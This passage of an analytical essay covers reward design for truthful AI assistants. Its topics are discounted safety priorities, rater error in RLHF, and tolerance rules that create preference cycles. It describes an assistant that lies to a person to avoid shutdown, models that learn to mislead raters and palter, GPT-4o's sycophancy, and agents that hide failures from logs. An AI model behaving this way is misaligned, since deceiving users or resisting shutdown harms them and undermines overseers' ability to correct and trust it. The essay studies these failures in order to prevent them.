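Nayebi posted the preprint in July 2025 and revised it that November. The limit of 1/11 also applies to the version published in February 2026, because it keeps the same margins, ε₀ and condition and refers readers to the preprint for proofs. In that version, Nayebi suggests rounding the caution score to coarser steps when |c| is small. This can raise |c| to 1, where the limit is 1/11. The preprint also proposed, as future work, enlarging the gaps between weights as γ approaches 1. Under the same condition, larger gaps would increase B_max along with the margins.

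### The cost of a late failure

Even where the margins are large enough, the bound on failure grows quickly with the number of rounds. A lie in round t changes the return by only γᵗ times as much as a lie at the start, counting the first round as 0. A planner that is allowed a fixed error can therefore lie more often in later rounds. To account for this, Nayebi divides the error by γᵗ for each round and adds up the results. The probability of any failure is then at most the combined error, times a constant that depends on the margins, times

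1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾

| γ | Can the margins meet the condition? | Sum over 10 rounds | Sum over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | Yes, if \|c\| is close to 1 | 5.6 × 10⁹ | about 8 × 10¹⁰⁶ |
| 0.9 | No | 17 | 339,000 |
| 0.99 | No | 10.5 | 171 |

With γ = 1/12, the error would have to be below about one part in five billion for the bound to be informative over ten rounds, even before multiplying by the constant. With γ = 0.99, the sum is manageable, but the condition on the margins fails.

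Some of this growth comes from adding up separate bounds for each round, but some of it is real. With γ = 0.9, a policy that lies only in the hundredth round loses about 1/34,000 as much as one that lies only in the first. If the planner's permitted error exceeds that loss, its policy can lie in the hundredth round every time.

The theorem also guarantees that people will do at least as well as if they had shut the assistant down at once. Nayebi notes that this bound is informative only if g, the lowest expected task score in any round without a failure, is at least B. But no task score can exceed B, so g would have to equal B exactly, and the formula then allows no error.

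### Does the priority fail at larger discount factors?

The condition on the margins is sufficient but not necessary. It assumes that correcting one lie could change every later round from the best possible to the worst possible, and most corrections would not do this. A different comparison gives a condition that can hold for any γ below 1.

Suppose that in every round the assistant can wait for permission and send a true message with no avoidable impact, and that this earns full marks on the four safety scores. Consider a policy that always does so. Any other policy can gain at most 2Bα₅ per round over it from the task score, or 2Bα₅/(1−γ) in total. Each failure costs at least |c|α₄, since a lie costs 2α₃ and failing to wait costs 2α₁, both of which are larger. The best policy therefore never fails if

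|c|α₄ > 2Bα₅/(1−γ)

This is the one-round condition W3 with the right-hand side multiplied by the effective horizon. With B = 1, |c| = 0.1 and α₅ = 1, α₄ has to exceed 200 for γ = 0.9, 2,000 for γ = 0.99 and 20,000 for γ = 0.999. In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi criticised an earlier proposal on the grounds that an unrestricted task reward can outweigh any finite penalty. A bounded task reward can also outweigh a fixed penalty if it arrives over enough rounds, so α₄ has to grow with the horizon.

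The comparison also assumes that the assistant keeps getting full safety marks after shutdown. Nayebi's description of the game specifies only the task utility after shutdown. The deference score is 1 for waiting, −1 for the other two moves and 0 otherwise, so a natural reading is that a shut-down assistant gets 0 for deference in every later round.

On that reading, the priority does fail. The weights are again 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1, with γ = 0.9. If an honest message would lead the person to switch the assistant off for good and a lie would keep it running, lying loses 44 in truthfulness, but staying on earns 34 for deference in every later round, a discounted total of 34 × 9, or 306. The impact and task scores can reduce the difference by at most 41, so the lie gives the higher return. The assistant deceives the person to keep earning reward for deferring to her, and raising the weight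 on deference strengthens that incentive.

If the zero point is moved so that waiting scores 0 and the other moves −2, and a true message scores 0 and a false one −2, the assistant no longer loses any safety marks by being shut down. This shift changes nothing in a single round, but over many rounds it makes the condition above enough to prevent the lie.

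## How well do raters separate what is true from what pleases them?

The previous sections applied weights and discounts to a truthfulness score assumed to be correct. In practice, people supply that score, usually as part of one overall judgement about which reply is better. The score depends on what developers ask raters to judge and on which falsehoods the raters notice.

### What developers ask raters to do

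Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reprint part of OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT. They define a truthful reply as one that "contains accurate information, and doesn't mislead the user". The cheerful remark that the savings balance will grow every year would fail this test, although it is literally true. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness come before helpfulness. A rater should choose the less truthful of two replies only if three conditions hold together:

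- It is much more helpful than the other.
- It is only slightly less truthful.
- The task is not in a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

In the savings example, the flattering reply fails the second condition and probably the third, so raters should prefer the accurate one. The two interest-rate forecasts from the first section, with T = 0.90 and T = 0.89, are a closer case. If the second were much more helpful, a rater should prefer it in casual conversation but not in advice about a loan. The rule is not lexical, because helpfulness can outweigh a small gap in truthfulness when little is at stake. Under the instructions, raters should decide borderline cases by asking which reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which is close to asking which one they like more.

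Raters followed this rule only when they evaluated the finished models. When they labelled training data for the reward model, OpenAI had them put helpfulness above both truthfulness and harmlessness, even though Ouyang and colleagues write that the latter two are "what we really care about". They explain that the other order would have required difficult decisions, such as when a model should refuse a request.

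InstructGPT was still more truthful than GPT-3, the model OpenAI started from. On tasks where the reply should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising a text, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. OpenAI also trained InstructGPT on answers written by people, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preference labels. But it does show that putting helpfulness first need not make a model less truthful, since an inaccurate summary isn't much help.

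Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, collected the two judgements from separate groups of crowdworkers. They told one group to imagine how happy they would be with each reply and to score it from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. They told the other group to check each reply for particular kinds of error and to look up its facts on Wikipedia or Google. The first group's scores are close to the approval score A, and the second group's marks for factual errors to a measurement of T.

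### What agreement between raters measures

OpenAI's training labellers agreed with one another on 72.6 per cent of comparisons, and a second group who had produced no training data agreed on 77.3 per cent. Suppose every comparison has a shared answer and each labeller departs from it at random with probability e. Two labellers then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which makes e about one in six for the training labellers and about one in eight for the second group. This is only a rough estimate of random error, because some comparisons are harder than others and some differences are matters of taste.

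These figures are about overall preference, and they would be just as high if everyone made the same mistake about a fact. OpenAI chose labellers partly by how well their rankings matched those of its own researchers, but this would catch factual mistakes only where the researchers had noticed them.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model could predict the choices of people it had not learned from. They divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the groups they were trained on with 72.4 per cent accuracy and those of the fifth group with 69.6 per cent, so most of what the models had learned was common to all the labellers. That is reassuring if the labellers shared good judgement, but an error that most of them shared would carry over to new raters just as well.

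### Confident wording and missed errors

Measuring raters' errors about facts requires an independent check on what is true. Hosking and colleagues provided one by checking some of the replies themselves.

Their first experiment covered 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. They compared one group's overall scores with the errors the other group had marked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, even though the workers had marked them.

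The experiment also tested whether workers could judge facts separately from other qualities. Some replies were irrelevant because the same model had written them for a different prompt. There was no reason to expect more false statements in these replies, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request, but workers still marked factual errors in them more often. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and that it affects how they judge each error. If so, truthfulness scores partly reflect approval, even when a developer collects the two scores separately.

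In a second experiment, they told the models to write either cautiously or assertively and hid this instruction from the workers. The table shows the share of replies in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style requested | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the workers marked was real, they found only about 57 per cent of the errors in cautious replies, 21 per cent in replies with no requested style, and 9 per cent in assertive ones. Ranking the three styles by the workers' figures also gives the opposite order from ranking them by the authors' figures. A reward for T based on the workers' marks would favour the assertive style, which was the least accurate by the authors' count.

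Random error can't produce this result. If workers had misjudged true and false replies equally often, say 10 per cent of the time, they would have missed a tenth of the false replies but also marked a tenth of the true ones as wrong. Among the replies with no requested style, true ones were much more common, so workers would have marked about 26 per cent as wrong, more than the 20.3 per cent that really were. They actually marked 4.3 per cent, so most of their mistakes must have been missed errors.

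The authors' figures are less exact than they look. They checked 300 replies for each kind of error across five styles (the other two varied the complexity of the language), so each percentage comes from about 60 replies and has a standard error of around 5 points. The 22-point gap for assertive replies is far too large to be chance, but the difference between the authors' own figures for assertive and cautious replies could be. The authors also knew what they were testing, and they concede that their marks are not strictly unbiased. In the first experiment they combined four workers' marks on each reply by majority vote. If they did the same in the second, the vote would have removed some errors that only one worker noticed.

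### How much do preference data reward flattery?

Most training data record only which reply a rater preferred, so researchers have to infer why. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined the helpfulness comparisons in hh-rlhf, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. It described each pair of replies by 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected a reply's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, and truthfulness also raised a reply's chance of being preferred.

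This kind of regression is a weighted sum whose weights come from the raters' choices. The result doesn't suggest that raters gave truth strict priority or that they ignored it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests that the effect is smaller and depends more on context. This reanalysis examined hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment with a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Validity matters because, if the savings user says that interest compounds, a rater who prefers the reply that agrees with her isn't mistaking flattery for truth. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The direction and size of the effect depended on the validity of the claim, the user's openness, the subject and how the labels were collected.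 The paper also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred replies than in rejected ones across four datasets.

The systematic preference for agreement in these datasets is real but modest. It is probably smaller than the random variation between individual raters, judging by the number of ties and how often OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another. The comparison is loose because the preference is a difference in averages, while the variation is in single choices.

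Even a small average bonus for agreement can matter, because training can exploit it if it is consistent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally identifies a form of labeller bias that predicts when a learned reward will favour agreement over correctness, and explains how optimising against that reward makes the model agree more often with false premises. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises a condition of this kind. To a first approximation, agreement rises if the replies that endorse a user's belief have a higher average learned reward than the others, and falls if they have a lower one. In the savings example, this means comparing all the congratulating replies that the original model might write with all the correcting ones, so a single badly judged pair would hardly affect the result.

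People who are flattered may not recognise it as a fault. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. If a developer had asked these participants which model was more reliable, their answers would have been another measure of approval.

### What happens to rater error after training

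Most of the replies in the datasets above came from models that had not yet been trained on the raters' preferences. Such training changes the replies and how often people misjudge them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, then compared their verdicts with known correct answers. Some questions were about long passages of text (QuALITY) and others were programming problems (APPS). After training on human feedback, the models were no better at the tasks but better at convincing people. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1 per cent on QuALITY and 18.3 per cent on APPS.

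This added error is systematic, because it makes people accept wrong answers more often. Wen and colleagues used a standard training procedure and did not ask the models to mislead anyone. People might have caught more of the errors with more time, though most raters work under some time limit. A developer who measures rater error before training will probably underestimate the error after training. If raters miss one kind of falsehood more than others, that kind earns more reward, and the trained model produces more of it.

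Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured how training for satisfaction changes a model's statements when the experimenter controls what the model knows. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech indifferent to truth. The model played a shopping assistant, and a customer asked which of three products had a particular feature. The model had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it didn't, or no information either way. Each type had 1,200 scenarios. The table shows how often two of Meta's Llama models claimed that the cheapest product had the feature, before and after training on feedback.

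| Model | What its information said | Claimed the feature before | Claimed the feature after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b | Has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3-8b | Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3-8b | Lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama-2-7b | Has it | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Llama-2-7b | Not specified | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Llama-2-7b | Lacks it | 18.8% | 70.9% |

Because the three types of scenario were equally common, we can calculate how often a "yes" was supported by the model's information. About 73 per cent of Llama-3-8b's positive claims were supported before training and about 39 per cent afterwards. A model that always said yes would have scored 33 per cent. The errors also shifted towards saying yes. When the product had the feature, the share of replies that wrongly denied it fell from 3.7 to 1.2 per cent.

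Liang and colleagues asked the model separately whether the product had the feature, and treated the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. After training, this belief tracked the facts about as well as before, but the model's claims followed it much less closely. In the terms of the first section, this is a failure of honesty more than of capability, although token probabilities are an imperfect measure of what a model believes.

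At the same time, more than 80 per cent of the trained model's replies received the top satisfaction rating of 5, an increase of 48 per cent. Misleading but literally true statements, which Liang and colleagues call paltering, rose by 57.8 per cent, and claims without evidence by 55.6 per cent. In one conversation, a customer said she needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the model recommended the cheapest one listed with such a filter, at 302 dollars. Afterwards, it recommended a 268-dollar vacuum cleaner that "may meet your requirement", without mentioning that the listing didn't specify the filter.

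After training, paltering also lowered the quality of customers' purchases the most. In a regression that held the other kinds of misleading language fixed, the estimated drop from paltering grew from 0.49 before training to 0.89 afterwards, while the drop from unverified claims hardly changed, from 0.58 to 0.53. A checker who looked only for false sentences would give a paltering reply T = 1, just like the cheerful remark about savings.

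The increases were much smaller outside the shop. In 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, the four forms of misleading language that the researchers tracked rose by roughly 8 to 10 per cent each, and on political questions by 4 to 10 per cent. The trained models came from the team's earlier work, and *Machine Bullshit* doesn't say whether people or simulated raters supplied the feedback. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about training for immediate satisfaction, but weaker evidence about how human raters judge truth.

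### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-documented case outside the laboratory, the raters were ChatGPT users, who can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply and had no instructions on how to judge it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and finished the next day. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

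OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days later, described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". It attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

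According to the second account, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes involving memory and more recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs data.

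OpenAI didn't publish its weights either, but the savings example shows how adding a signal can have this effect. Suppose the reward is 0.8T + A, which gives the accurate reply 1.1 and the flattering one 0.9. The developer then adds a second signal that also measures liking and has half the weight of A. The reward becomes 0.8T + 1.5A, and the flattering reply now beats the accurate one by 1.35 to 1.25, although the weight on truthfulness hasn't changed.

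Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard evaluations of capability and behaviour looked good, but none of the evaluations that decided whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. But the test measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to please people would be expected to pass. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

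The error in this episode was systematic. Averaging over ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users makes one person's careless click negligible, but it doesn't remove a shared tendency to reward agreement. It is harder to say how much the update reduced truthfulness, because OpenAI published no figures on false statements, and a model may encourage an impulsive decision without making one.

Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' observations and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, OpenAI had proposed weighting long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. That would help when users soon tire of flattery, but not when a savings forecast fails ten years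 later.

### Lay, expert and AI raters

One response to these errors is to use more raters, or different ones. Liang and colleagues compared ordinary people with an AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini. They asked 1,200 people to read an assistant's reply and say whether it contained one kind of misleading language, with ten people for each combination of reply and kind. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and for unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering, and 0.03 for vague qualifiers such as "studies suggest".

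The raters agreed so little that a single rater's answer is mostly noise. This is partly because they saw only the user's question and the reply, whereas paltering depends on what the assistant knew and left out. Someone who reads that a fund has "demonstrated strong returns" can't tell that the assistant also had a warning about its risks.

The AI judge agreed with the majority of the ten people on 90 per cent of replies for unverified claims and on 70 per cent for paltering. When at least eight of the ten agreed, it matched them every time. In a follow-up, 300 people saw the judge's verdicts and reasoning, and endorsed them 89 to 96 per cent of the time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the verdict first probably influenced these answers. Neither study compared the judge with an independent record of what was true, so a falsehood that both the judge and the majority missed would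 count as agreement.

Whether random or systematic error is larger depends on the task. Random disagreement seems to be larger when raters make a single judgement about overall quality or subtle misdirection. For plain factual errors, the crowdworkers' marks differed from the authors' mainly because the crowdworkers missed errors, especially when the wording was confident. Developers can reduce random error by collecting more labels. If five raters each depart from the right answer one time in six, independently, their majority is wrong about 4 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 30 per cent chance of noticing a confident falsehood, a majority notices it just 16 per cent of the time, so voting makes the result worse. Systematic error is therefore probably larger than random error in the pooled labels that developers train on.

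*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that people who label data under the same conditions may develop the same bias, and that quality checks based on agreement between raters don't remove it. If four of five raters wrongly believe that money doubles in ten years at 4 per cent interest, such a check will flag the fifth for disagreeing.

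## What does rater error do to a strict priority?

Suppose raters mark each reply as true or false, and the developer uses the share who mark it true as its truthfulness score. Let h be the chance that a rater accepts a true reply and f the chance that she accepts a false one. With perfect raters, h is 1 and f is 0, so the accurate reply about the savings account leads the flattering one by 1 on truthfulness. With imperfect raters it leads by h − f. Flattery still gains 0.6 in approval, so the weighted sum wT + A ranks the accurate reply first only if h is greater than f and

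w > 0.6 / (h − f)

| Raters accept a truth | Raters accept a falsehood | Measured gap | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 91% | 0.09 | 6.7 |
| 60% | 70% | −0.1 | none is enough |

### Random error

The second row of the table covers random error, where raters mislabel true and false replies equally often, with probability e. The gap then shrinks to 1 − 2e. If e is 0.3, the gap is 0.4, so the weight has to be 2.5 times as large as with perfect raters. If e is one in six, the rough estimate for OpenAI's training labellers, the weight has to be 1.5 times as large. The order of the two replies stays the same as long as e is below one half.

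A lexical rule uses only the order, so it needs no correction if the developer has enough labels to measure the order. Narrow gaps require many labels. Suppose one kind of forecast is true 90 per cent of the time and another 89 per cent. With perfect raters, it takes about 7,500 labels for each kind of forecast before the measured difference is twice its standard error. With e = 0.3, it takes about 112,500.

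Random error does more damage when raters compare replies instead of marking each one. If they pick the true reply over the false one only 70 per cent of the time, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, however important the raters think truth is. Suppose the same raters pick the livelier of two equally true replies 95 per cent of the time, because liveliness is easy to judge. The difference for liveliness is then ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. A reward model trained only on these two kinds of comparison, and which added the effects of truth and liveliness, would score a lively falsehood 2.1 higher than a dull truth. This would happen even though every rater tried to put truth first, because the size of a learned difference depends on how consistently raters choose, and they were more consistent about liveliness.

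### Systematic error

In the last row of the table, raters accept a confident falsehood 70 per cent of the time and a plainly worded truth 60 per cent of the time. The flattering reply now leads by 0.6 + 0.1w, so raising the weight w increases this lead, from 0.7 at w = 1 to 10.6 at w = 100.

It can even spoil a reward that would otherwise work. Suppose this user prefers bad news to false hope, so the accurate reply has A = 0.9 and the flattering one has A = 0.3. Approval alone would select the accurate reply. With these raters, any w above 6 selects the flattering one, and so does a strict priority, because approval can't outweigh a difference in truthfulness scores, however wrong those scores are.

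The third row is less extreme and probably more common. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers found at most about 9 per cent of the factual errors in assertive replies, so f was at least 0.91. A weight of 6.7 would be enough if such workers accepted every plainly worded truth, but no weight would be enough if they wrongly rejected more than 9 per cent of those truths.

### Correcting the labels

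A developer who knows h and f can undo the error on average by replacing the measured score m with (m − f)/(h − f). This works even when h is less than f and the scores are in reverse order, because dividing by a negative number restores the order. But h and f are hard to know. They differ between confident and cautious wording, so the developer needs to check a sample of each style independently. She also needs to repeat the checks during training, since Wen and colleagues found that people accept more wrong answers from a model after training than before.

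Another approach is to look for labels that don't fit the rest. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes R3M, a method that adds a separate correction term to the Bradley–Terry formula for every comparison and penalises the total size of these terms. Most of them stay at zero. When a label contradicts the learned reward strongly enough, a nonzero correction gives a lower total loss than changing the reward to fit the label, so the label loses most of its influence.

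Bukharin and colleagues prove that this recovers the true reward as the number of labels grows, provided the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly. Their upper bound on the squared error contains a term proportional to the share of corrupted labels, so if that share stays at a sixth however many labels the developer collects, the bound doesn't shrink to zero.

The researchers tested R3M on simulated robots, using labels computed from the true reward and then corrupted. In the Hopper task with the noisiest random labels, ordinary training reached 36 per cent of the return from training on the true reward, and R3M reached 65 per cent. The gains were smaller when the researchers reversed the clearest comparisons, an error closer to that of raters who confidently accept an obvious falsehood. At the highest rate they tried, equivalent to 100 reversed labels in a batch of 1,000, ordinary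 training reached 9 per cent in the HalfCheetah task and R3M reached 21 per cent.

Like quality checks based on agreement between raters, R3M doesn't help when most raters share the mistake.

### Nayebi's bound on lying

Nayebi turns score error into a limit on how often the assistant lies. In the one-round version of the five-score design,

probability of lying ≤ (planning error + 4 × score error) / Δ₂

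Planning error is how far the policy's expected return falls short of the best possible. Score error is the largest difference between the learned and true totals across all histories. Δ₂ is the margin for lying, which was 21 with the example weights. If planning is perfect and the learned total is never wrong by more than 0.05, the assistant lies less than 1 per cent of the time.

This condition is demanding because the truthfulness score, which runs from −1 to 1 and has a weight of 22, must be accurate to within 0.0023 even if every other score is exact. A larger weight on truthfulness raises the margin, but it also multiplies the error in the truthfulness score. If that score can be wrong by η, the bound stays above 2η for any weight.

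The paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the worst-case error. A learned truthfulness score could be nearly perfect on average and still give one confident falsehood the highest possible score, and training an assistant to maximise the score would push it towards that falsehood.

In another respect the bound is too pessimistic. Suppose planning is perfect, the other four scores are exact, and the assistant's observation determines which sentences are true. A lie then has a learned truthfulness score of at most −1 + η, and a true message at least 1 − η. Repeating Nayebi's replacement of each lie with a true message shows that the best policy never lies if

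α₃ > (α₄/2 + Bα₅) / (1 − η)

This is condition W2 with the right-hand side divided by 1 − η. If raters mislabel at random with probability e, the expected score is wrong by η = 2e, so the divisor is 1 − 2e, the same factor as for the weighted sum. With e = 0.3, α₃ has to exceed 28.75 instead of 11.5 to ensure that lying never increases the reward. Nayebi's bound is above 1 in this case, so it gives no information. Once η reaches 1, a lie may score as high as the truth, and no weight is large enough.

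### What raters can't see

Raters miss some falsehoods because they can't see the evidence. Suppose the assistant writes that it has looked up the bank's terms and the balance will reach 14,800 dollars. The rater can't tell whether it really looked. If she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it did, the sentence gets an expected T of 0.9 whether or not it is true. The measured gap in T between the true and false cases is zero, so w makes no difference. If looking up the terms takes a few seconds and lowers approval by 0.01, the assistant earns more by not looking. A strict priority gives the same result, because the two options tie on truthfulness and the choice then depends on approval.

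*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this kind of problem in general. The rater in its model sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares replies or actions by their expected return under that belief. If a developer treats her choices as if she had seen everything, training maximises how good the results look to her.

Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees is a fixed function of what happened. They prove that if a policy is best in her estimation but not in fact, it must show at least one of two faults when compared with a truly best policy that she underrates. One is deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better than the truly best one partly by making the rater overestimate it more. The other is overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value to stop her underestimating it.

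Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs software and can redirect error messages away from the log. A rater who sees a log without errors can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If she thinks hiding is unlikely enough, training teaches the agent to hide failures. In their example of overjustification, the agent can turn on detailed logging that the rater doesn't want to read. If she is too suspicious of a short log, the agent learns to produce a long one.

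A strict priority reduces one of these two faults but makes the other, overjustification, worse. Suppose the assistant couldn't look up the bank's terms. It can admit this, with T = 1 and A = 0.3, or claim that it looked them up, with an expected T of 0.9 and A = 0.9. A weighted sum selects the admission only if w is above 6, while a strict priority selects it if there is any doubt about the claim. But if a page of yearly balances raises the rater's confidence in a true answer from 0.98 to 0.99, a strict priority also favors including that page, even if the user finds it tedious.

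A developer can do better by modelling what the rater believes when she sees a given log or reply. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four versions of the installation tasks. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected method found it in three. They attribute one of the three to luck, because the rater's choices didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. When two outcomes always look identical to her, a developer can infer from her choices only their average value to her, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. In the lookup example, a developer therefore can't learn from her choices how much she minds being lied to. Small mistakes in the model of her beliefs do only limited harm if her choices would otherwise determine the return.

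### Noisy scores and ties

The accurate reply and the cheerful remark are both true, so approval should decide between them. But a learned truthfulness model might score them 0.981 and 0.978. The strict rule then selects the accurate reply because of a 0.003 difference that is pure error, and a different random error could have reversed the choice. Continuous scores almost never tie exactly, so when replies are equally true, noise determines the choice that the designer had left to approval.

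Collecting more labels doesn't solve this, because it makes exact ties rarer even as it makes real differences in truthfulness clearer. If five raters each label a true reply correctly 70 per cent of the time, two true replies receive the same number of "true" marks in about 27 per cent of cases. With 100 raters, they tie in about 6 per cent of cases.

The problem gets worse when a system chooses among many replies. Suppose half of the candidate replies are false, and the truthfulness model scores nearly all of them correctly but gives one false reply in 1,000 a higher score than any true one. The strict rule then selects a false reply about 0.5 per cent of the time with ten candidates, 39 per cent with 1,000, and 99 per cent with 10,000. The model is equally accurate in all three cases, but a larger pool is more likely to contain an overrated false reply, and the strict rule selects one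 whenever the pool contains any. A weighted sum with a very large w behaves almost the same way.

### Tolerances create cycles

The obvious remedy for missing ties is a tolerance, which treats two truthfulness scores as equal when they are close. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and there are three forecasts:

- X has T = 0.90 and A = 0.2.
- Y has T = 0.86 and A = 0.5.
- Z has T = 0.82 and A = 0.8.

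X and Y differ by 0.04 in truthfulness, so approval decides and Y beats X. For the same reason, Z beats Y. But X and Z differ by 0.08, so truthfulness decides and X beats Z. Each forecast beats one of the others and loses to the other, so none is best. If a system compares two of them and then compares the winner with the third, the result depends on which pair it compares first. Starting with X and Y leads to Z, starting with Y and Z leads to X, and starting with X and Z leads to Y.

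Psychologists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported that people's choices form consistent, predictable cycles under certain conditions. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* tests language models for the same pattern and describes gambles designed to expose it. In a series of five gambles, the chance of winning rises in small equal steps while the prize falls. Someone who follows the rule chooses between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning.

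Researchers disagree about whether people choose like this. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) explain in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because his statistical analysis didn't allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. Ranyard and Taylor report in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications supported him, but later research cast doubt on the strength of the evidence. So human raters may not produce many cycles, but a developer who writes a tolerance into the rule for comparing replies will produce them regardless.

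The cycle can arise only because there is a second score. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) presents a result by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng about preferences that ignore differences below a threshold. With one score, X can tie with Y and Y with Z even though X beats Z, so ties are not transitive, but there is no cycle. With thresholds on several scores, strict cycles become possible.

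No single reward fits a cycle, since Y would have to score more than X, Z more than Y, and X more than Z. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) states that if every item has one score, the margins of preference around any three items must add up to zero. Any part of the data that violates this condition is a cyclical component that scores can't represent.

The scores a reward model learns from such data depend on which pairs the raters compare. Suppose they follow the tolerance rule 90 per cent of the time. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives X, Y and Z the same score. If they compare only neighbours, X with Y and Y with Z, the best fit puts Z above X by 2 ln 9, or 4.39. The model then predicts that raters would choose Z over X about 99 per cent of the time, although they would actually do so 10 per cent of the time.

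Training in small steps carries a similar risk. If each new policy has to beat only the previous one, truthfulness can fall by 0.04 at a time as long as approval rises a little. After 20 steps it has fallen from 0.90 to 0.10, though no single step exceeded the tolerance. Comparing every policy with the same starting point would prevent this.

A developer could also compare each reply only with the one that has the highest T, keep those within 0.05 of it, and choose among these by approval. This rule always selects a reply, but its choice depends on options that it rejects. With all three forecasts available, it keeps X and Y and selects Y. Without X, it would keep Y and Z and select Z.

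### A cutoff avoids the cycle

A cutoff treats every truthfulness score above a fixed level as good enough. With a cutoff of 0.85, the rule compares replies by the lesser of T and 0.85 and breaks ties by approval. X and Y both count as 0.85, so Y beats X on approval. Z stays at 0.82 and loses to both, so the order is Y, X, Z. No set of replies can produce a cycle under this rule, because each reply has a fixed pair of numbers and the rule ranks those pairs lexicographically. With a tolerance, whether a reply's score counts as equal depends on the reply it is compared with.

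A cutoff also solves the problem of missing ties. The accurate reply and the cheerful remark, at 0.981 and 0.978, both pass, so approval decides between them. The cutoff can also reduce the harm from rare scoring mistakes. With 1,000 candidates, a false reply that the model scores as true is chosen only if it is the best liked of the roughly 500 that pass. If approval is unrelated to truth, a false reply is chosen about 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent under the strict rule. If people like falsehoods more, this advantage largely disappears.

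However, the rule ignores all differences above the cutoff and magnifies tiny ones around it. A reply with T = 0.86 ties on truthfulness with one that is certainly true, while a reply scored 0.849 loses to one scored 0.851 regardless of approval. Small rating errors near the cutoff can therefore change which reply wins. Skalse and Abate showed that a cutoff also needs more than a single Markov reward.

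### Inferring ranked rewards from noisy choices

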